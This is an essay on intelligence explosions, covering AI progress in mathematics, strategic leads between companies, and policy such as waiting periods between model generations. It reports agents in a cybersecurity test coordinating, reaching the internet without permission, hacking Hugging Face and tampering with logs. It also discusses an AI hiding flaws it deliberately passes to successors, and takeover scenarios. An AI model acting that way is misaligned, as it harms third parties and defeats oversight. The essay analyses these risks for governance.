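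The argument gives reason to think both that intelligence could far exceed Einstein's and that an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) presents it as a warning to forecasters who treat the step from an ordinary person to Einstein as about as large as the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee.

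Hofstadter had a point about how long AI would take to cross the human range, because small differences in design can produce large differences in results. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's scientific output was well over twice that of an average person, though his brain was not twice the size. On a scale of theorems proved, chimpanzees and most people would score zero. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from amateur play in the 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range.

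In mathematics, however, AI crossed the range of human ability quickly. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), language models began to excel in high school competitions only in 2025. By the end of 2026, AI had settled questions that had defeated the best mathematicians for generations. So the narrow-span argument seems to predict progress well in some fields and badly in others. The claim that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's does not depend on how long AI takes to reach his level.

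In a related argument, Bostrom (2009) observes in the essay *Superintelligence* that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. Yet human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolution made the other changes to the brain by blind trial and error over a few million years. If such modest changes led from forest tools to the Moon landing, further changes of similar size might lead equally far.

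The main objection is that people got to the Moon mostly by accumulating knowledge. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and they can talk and write, so each generation starts from what the last one learned. A species can start accumulating knowledge only once. On this view, better brains alone account for a fairly small part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and even much better ones would not bring a comparable leap.

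Yudkowsky presents this objection at length and accepts part of it. He agrees that humans have crossed qualitative thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them. For example, people cannot transfer a skill directly from one head to another or add to their brains when a problem gets harder. He also admits that the first bit of accumulation might matter more than all later improvements to it, and that growth records are little help in deciding.

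The objection seems to me to succeed against any attempt to use chimpanzees to estimate the size of the next leap.

It is a much weaker reason to think the leap would be small, because an AI would start with nearly everything people have written down.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Ord warns against the opposite mistake of treating the final system as omniscient or perfectly rational. Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes do this because they assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. It could stop much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible mind. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. The first AI in the series may also have some limitation that its successors never overcome. Ord adds that two intelligence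 explosions need not end at the same level.

Even a perfect reasoner could not predict everything. In chaotic systems, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, a superintelligence would need starting measurements about 1,000 times as precise to forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy. Better reasoning could get more out of the available measurements, but it could not replace missing ones.

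Other problems take too many steps. A common type of encryption key has 128 binary digits, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. In some games, skill hardly matters. An adult who plays noughts and crosses carefully can always draw, even against a superintelligence. A perfect chess player who starts with only a king will lose to any child who knows how to checkmate.

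These limits apply to a problem as stated, but an intelligent system can often reach the same goal by solving a different problem. If it cannot break the encryption, it might find a flaw in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key. Similarly, people cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but they can build roofs to stay dry. One can therefore infer little from a list of impossible tasks about which goals are out of reach.

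The need for experiments is a more practical limit. Yudkowsky points out that particle physicists and astronomers already book every minute on their instruments, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their research. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment, and pure mathematics needs almost no equipment. He thinks a superintelligence in the thirteenth century might take a long time to build advanced tools, but one today could use existing laboratories and vast amounts of data. He suggests picturing it as a fast-thinking civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection.

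In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that if AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology did not follow. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because he had in mind a superintelligence that would go on to use the answer, and AlphaFold is a specialised program. But it does show that much work can remain after a step that looked decisive.

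### Intelligence and power among people

Sceptics suspect that intelligence stops being very useful not far above the human level. The most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful, and sceptics ask whether the mathematician Terence Tao could become the richest person in the world if he wanted to.

One reply is that people differ too little in intelligence for this comparison to reveal much. Height matters in basketball, but among professional players it is a poor guide to who scores most. Comparing people with dogs would make intelligence look far more important. Many clever people also don't want wealth or office, and those who do still have only one body and 24 hours a day. Finally, the skills that bring power, such as judging people and forming alliances, are intellectual skills, so a system that lacked them would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

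These replies are good, but they do not show that intelligence automatically brings power. Power also depends on money, legal authority, trust and control of physical things. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so intelligence can take a long time to produce power when it starts with nothing. A superintelligence would start with far more, including human science and probably a company eager to put it to work. How quickly it could gain influence would depend partly on what its owners let it control.

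### Forecasts for mathematics and the results

Recent events in mathematics are the best evidence that people expect too little of AI. In the spring of 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom included a question of Paul Erdős's in a list of ten favourite problems, partly to show that not all of Erdős's problems were easy. The question was how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that a month later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it. The Ars Technica article, published in June, still predicted that people and AI would complement each other for some time, because people could think more deeply about a single problem, but it warned that this might not last.

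The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, seemed much less likely to be solved soon. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

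The results then came within weeks of one another:

- On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the conjecture. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime.
- Later that month, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.
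- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself.
- In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

A single surprise would not discredit the superforecasters, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Journalists also tend to quote the forecasts that turned out worst. But the errors here all point the same way, and some came from people who knew the problems extremely well.

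This may be partly because they were picturing a better mathematician. Bloom says a person who solved the unit distance problem would have had to spend serious time on it, go against Erdős's opinion, want to move the problem into number theory, and know a specialised branch of that subject. Few people met all these conditions. The AI combined "superhuman levels of patience" with knowledge of a huge range of techniques.

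The Riemann proof is even less like the work of a person. It has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands it, although the computer checks took only a day.

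The same proof also suggests that people had expected too much of the AI that would first produce it. In Bostrom's book, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material. After the actual proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But a mathematician directed Claude, the AI that helped find the proof, towards a promising approach, even if Claude often outpaced him. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI systems could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

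### Uneven ability

An AI may be better at some things than others, and even rare failures at easy work matter in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it will complete the job without an error only 36 percent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects two tempting inferences, that such failures show AI is not really intelligent and that the Riemann proof shows it can do anything. Even a system with outstanding general intelligence may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and excellent performance on one kind of task does not guarantee ability at others. A future system could therefore be far better than people at designing AI, and dangerous or useful for that reason, even if it sometimes misread photographs.

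### Why present systems are limited evidence

Today's AI learns largely from human writing and from tasks that a computer can score. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make such systems good at work that a computer can't score. If he is right, AI's results in mathematics may be a poor guide to its ability in politics or business. But an intelligence explosion might produce systems that learn quite differently, and AI researchers would try to fix current weaknesses, so today's strengths and failures may not carry over.

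Ability far above the human level will also become harder to measure. A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands, but it can't check a political strategy or a plan to reorganise a company in the same way, so people would have to judge those themselves or wait to see how they turned out.

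## How self-improvement changes the strategic situation

Most plans for managing AI rely on having time after a system is released. People discover its faults, developers fix them in the next version, and lawmakers and rival companies adjust to what the system can do. Many people expect this approach to fail for self-improving AI and want a different strategy. Some of their reasons depend only on progress being fast, whatever causes it, while others depend on AI doing the work of building AI, even if progress is slow.

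### Less time to notice and correct mistakes

Forethought illustrates how rapid progress would affect decisions by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

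An intelligence explosion would speed up technology but not human thinking. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. Forethought compares this uneven speedup to a world in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Testing has the same problem. Suppose evaluators need four weeks to examine a new model. If capability doubles every year, the best systems improve by about 5 percent in that time. If it doubles every month, they become almost twice as capable, and the evaluators' report is out of date when it appears. METR's investigation of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and the training dates in The Indian Express suggest that the company finished training one or two new models before it ended. Anthropic has also had trouble tracking its own pace. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging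 Indicators* (2026), the company warned in its October securities filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had happened before.

None of this depends on self-improvement. A large increase in funding or a major discovery by human researchers could speed up progress just as much and leave people with just as little time.

### Flaws that pass to successors

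If people build each model themselves, they can leave a model's faults behind when they retire it. But if a model writes the training data, grading code and safety tests for its successor, its faults can spread to that successor and then to all later models. This danger depends on AI building AI, but it would exist even if each generation took two years.

Suppose each generation has a 1 percent chance of picking up a serious fault that the developers' checks miss, and every later generation inherits it. The chance that the current system has such a fault is about 4 percent after four generations and about 40 percent after fifty. But each generation also gives developers a new chance to find inherited faults. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding and removing such a fault each time, the chance that the current system has one never rises above about 9 percent.

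That reassuring result applies to accidents, but Ord worries that an AI with goals its developers did not intend could deliberately corrupt all its successors. It would then try to hide the fault, and copies of the same AI might help hide it if they did the checking. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they have less opportunity to notice such problems and lose the expertise to fix them.

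Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. This shows that present systems can cooperate to get around restrictions. It is weaker evidence that they could pass a hidden goal to a successor, because making a successor share their goals is a hard technical problem that human developers have not solved either.

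### Safety research and institutions falling behind

Self-improvement could also speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the work of making them safe. Suppose AI instantly does all the work that doesn't need people, but people must still do a tenth of the work in capability research and three tenths in safety research. Capability research then becomes ten times as fast, while safety research becomes only about 3.3 times as fast.

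Safety research may need more human involvement because its results are harder to score. A computer can check whether a new training method lowers the error rate, but not whether a model will behave well when nobody is watching. Chan and colleagues note that the problem of reliably overseeing AI with AI is still unsolved. They also point out that the order of advances matters, because models that can help design a virus might arrive before developers know how to prevent misuse.

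However, companies partly choose this imbalance. At the end of November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. AI could also help with safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so safety need not fall behind in every field as progress speeds up.

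Institutions are harder to speed up, because elections, court cases and treaty negotiations have their own schedules. Forethought argues that people therefore cannot leave every problem for a future superintelligence to solve. An agreement to share power, for example, is feasible only if the parties work on it before one side pulls ahead, because that side would then have little reason to sign.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

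If a rival is L months behind and capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). A six-month lag gives the factors of 1.4 and 64 from the earlier example, and the table shows other lags and doubling times.

| Rival's delay | Lead if capability doubles yearly | Lead if it doubles every three months | Lead if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
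| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

These delays are realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

What a factor of 64 means depends on what it measures. If it measures effective compute, each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, by the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. A factor of 1.4 then adds about two points, twice the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A factor of 64 adds 27 points, far more than the 16 that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

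The calculation assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind the leader. This makes sense if the rival repeats the leader's research or waits for its secrets to leak. If the rival can instead copy each new model as soon as the leader starts using it, it stays one model behind, and its delay shrinks as the models come faster.

A fixed delay between rivals gives the leader only a temporary advantage if progress eventually levels off. Suppose capability has been doubling yearly, and the leader then doubles its capability every month for six months before reaching a plateau. Its rival follows the same path six months later. The leader goes from being 1.4 times as capable as its rival to 64 times as capable in the first six months, and the rival catches up in the next six. The leader has to turn its advantage into something lasting within that year.

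Faster progress also makes it harder for a company to pause, because it loses more ground to its rivals. If capability doubles yearly, a company that pauses for six weeks falls about 8 percent behind a rival that keeps going. If capability doubles monthly, the same pause puts it behind by a factor of 2.6.

### Progress hidden inside one company

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Their most common reason was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Another was that a company with limited chips might earn more by using them for its own research than by serving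 customers. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

Other participants expected financial pressure to bring these systems to market, since AI companies constantly need investors' money. The figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* fit both views. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to keep a model to itself for some time, but it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute.

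The public already sees only part of AI progress. thezvi notes that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only if one also counts its unreleased models. Six months of secrecy would hide a modest improvement if capability doubled yearly, but if it doubled monthly, governments and rivals might be judging the company by systems 64 times less capable than the ones it was using.

Secrecy would be a problem with any powerful technology, but AI research is unusual because a secret AI system can help build its successor without ever being sold. A company that secretly invented a better battery would have to build factories and find customers before it gained much from the invention.

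### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what is sufficient depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from present and future attacks. An AI whose attack destroyed both civilisation and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage.

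A lead is decisive only if the leader also has abilities that work against its opponents, access to the physical world, enough time before others catch up, and the will to act. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, tests this idea on historical cases. One participant suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies, for instance by secretly advising one side in a human war.

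The same participant suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. The United States might also have been unwilling to gamble even with a good chance of winning, whereas an AI that cared only about the expected result might take the risk. KatjaGrace added that a small group within the country would have found it hard to dominate the world, even if the country as a whole could have done so.

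One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, roughly equivalent to having $10 trillion. Christiano replied that this would still give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Today's companies start from a much stronger position. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, so it would need to grow about 150-fold to reach $10 trillion.

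But a company that rich would still be subject to the state. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to take over other people's. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state seems about to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals may threaten or attack it first. The expectation of an intelligence explosion could therefore cause a war even if the explosion never happened.

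### Who gains from different explosions

Forethought argues that the distribution of power depends on which feedback loops drive the explosion.

| Source of the explosion | Who controls it | Countries likely to be involved | Distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The United States | Possibly concentrated in one country or company |
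| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | More widely shared |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy firms | Those countries, China, the Gulf states and many others | Broad |

In a software explosion, the leader already has the chips it needs, so suppliers have little bargaining power. If progress also requires new machines from the Netherlands and new factories in Taiwan, those countries can demand a share of the benefits or refuse to cooperate. The slowest kind of explosion favours countries that can build quickly, and Forethought suggests that authoritarian governments may have an advantage because they can permit rapid construction. A policy that blocked only the software loop might therefore spread power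 more widely, but it could also shift some power from the United States to China.

### Whether one project would pull away

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought an AI's improvements would be too closely tied to its own design for rivals to use easily, and that a self-improving system would gain more from its own work than from trade. Hanson expected useful advances to come in many small pieces from many organisations. He thought a project that bought, sold and copied these pieces would benefit from everyone's work, while one that worked alone would fall behind.

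Katja Grace made a similar point in 2014, arguing that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. That suggests the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed, which makes it hard to see how one project could suddenly leave everyone else behind.

So far, events have favoured Hanson. The leading companies use similar designs and stay within months of one another, and Anthropic apparently got the same boost from training models to reason that OpenAI got about a year earlier. But this closeness depends on information continuing to spread between them. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. If other companies do the same, each will have to rely more on its own discoveries,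 as Yudkowsky expected.

Christiano argued, against Yudkowsky, that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world in a year, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it over several years. Governments and rivals would see the economy change and have time to respond. In the 2014 discussion, he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give the AI's owner a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Yudkowsky later replied that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

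AI can now help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but world output is growing far below the 19 percent a year required for Christiano's four-year doubling. This fits Yudkowsky's view that AI's abilities can advance much faster than its economic effects. It does not refute Christiano's prediction, which fails only if output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four years.

Although Christiano expects gradual change, he has long put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. A gradual takeoff would give people more warning, but they could still fail to act on it.

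### Dangers that remain without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter Noahpinion in November 2026 that people spend too much effort debating whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He thinks that if one is possible, there is probably little anyone can do about it. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, and he does not believe governments could stop progress altogether. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins. AI has become superhuman at mathematics within three years without what people call an explosion. At that rate, it will soon outperform people in most fields anyway.

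Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would have smooth effects. Businesses usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to justify its cost, as they did with electricity, so its contribution to productivity comes suddenly. A steady rise in AI capability could therefore cause many sudden changes, each in a different industry.

Ord's example of a steady tenfold speed-up supports Smith's main point. Each year would bring a decade of progress, but the shape of the growth curve wouldn't change. If capability used to double yearly, it would now double ten times a year, and a six-month lead would mean a 32-fold advantage in capability. Six months of secrecy would hide five years of progress at the old pace, and institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond. The danger from inherited flaws would also remain if AI did most of the research, even though growth wasn't explosive.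 At Anthropic's present pace, roughly double the old one, a six-month lead would mean a 2-fold advantage instead of 1.4-fold.

Some conclusions do depend on an explosion. If the speed-up is steady, the factor of 32 stays the same as long as the rival's delay does, but it keeps increasing if growth accelerates. A rival that adopts the same methods gets the same speed, so starting first does not guarantee victory. A steady speed-up also gives less reason to expect a single moment after which no correction is possible, and strengthens the case for laws that governments can revise every few months.

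Smith's pessimism about policy seems overstated, because a government can slow the feedback loop without slowing all AI research. It could require a waiting period before a new model is used to help develop its successor, which would set a minimum time between generations. Suppose a generation now takes three months to develop, and work on the next one begins when the wait ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by only about 15 percent. If AI later cut development time to a week, the same wait would lengthen each cycle from one week to three. Even if development became instantaneous, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

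In practice, older models could continue the research during the wait, so the effect would be smaller. One company's waiting period also doesn't bind its rivals. But the rule has little effect at today's pace and a large one if progress becomes very fast, when people would most want it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

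### How companies and governments use the distinction

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues proposed three priorities for governments. They treated the automation of AI research as something to watch now and an intelligence explosion as a possible result. The paper, a warning from AI pioneers, was widely reported that month, including by Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

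The first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They could also place independent auditors inside the companies, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear plants.

Another priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how fast capability may increase, isolated networks for some tests, and the means to pause particular research in data centres. Countries could also share information about incidents and prepare to check whether others obey an agreement. These powers carry their own risks, since a government could, for instance, slow research at every company except the one it favoured.

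The remaining priority is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards on the government's own use of AI. Most of these measures would also be useful if AI kept improving at its present pace. Chan and colleagues argue that the possibility of an explosion makes them urgent, because they can take years to prepare and would come too late if work began only after progress was out of control.

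Anthropic's safety policy makes this distinction. Zinner explains that one way to cross the policy's threshold for automated research is to develop a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace by hiring more people would not qualify.

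On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expectations is sensible, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has taken place. But it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

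Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to keep more detailed records of AI development, use AI to monitor staff and models for dangerous behaviour, and run more thorough safety tests. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. According to thezvi, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. Yet an earlier version of the filing, quoted in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), also said that the company did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

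At the end of November, Anthropic adopted the 14-day waiting period for its own new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, though he said even a short delay would prevent a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He also called for laws that limit recursive self-improvement, require independent testing, and let regulators block the training or internal use of models that pose unacceptable risks. Rules on internal use matter because a model can speed up research long before the public hears of it.

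Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried most about concentrated power and AI progress accelerating in secret. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample was small and may overrepresent people interested in the subject, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part.

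The participants were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from companies or governments if an AI crossed them, but almost all favoured greater transparency. Setting a red line for self-improvement requires people to agree on when ordinary AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement. A company can report how much of its research AI does without settling that question.
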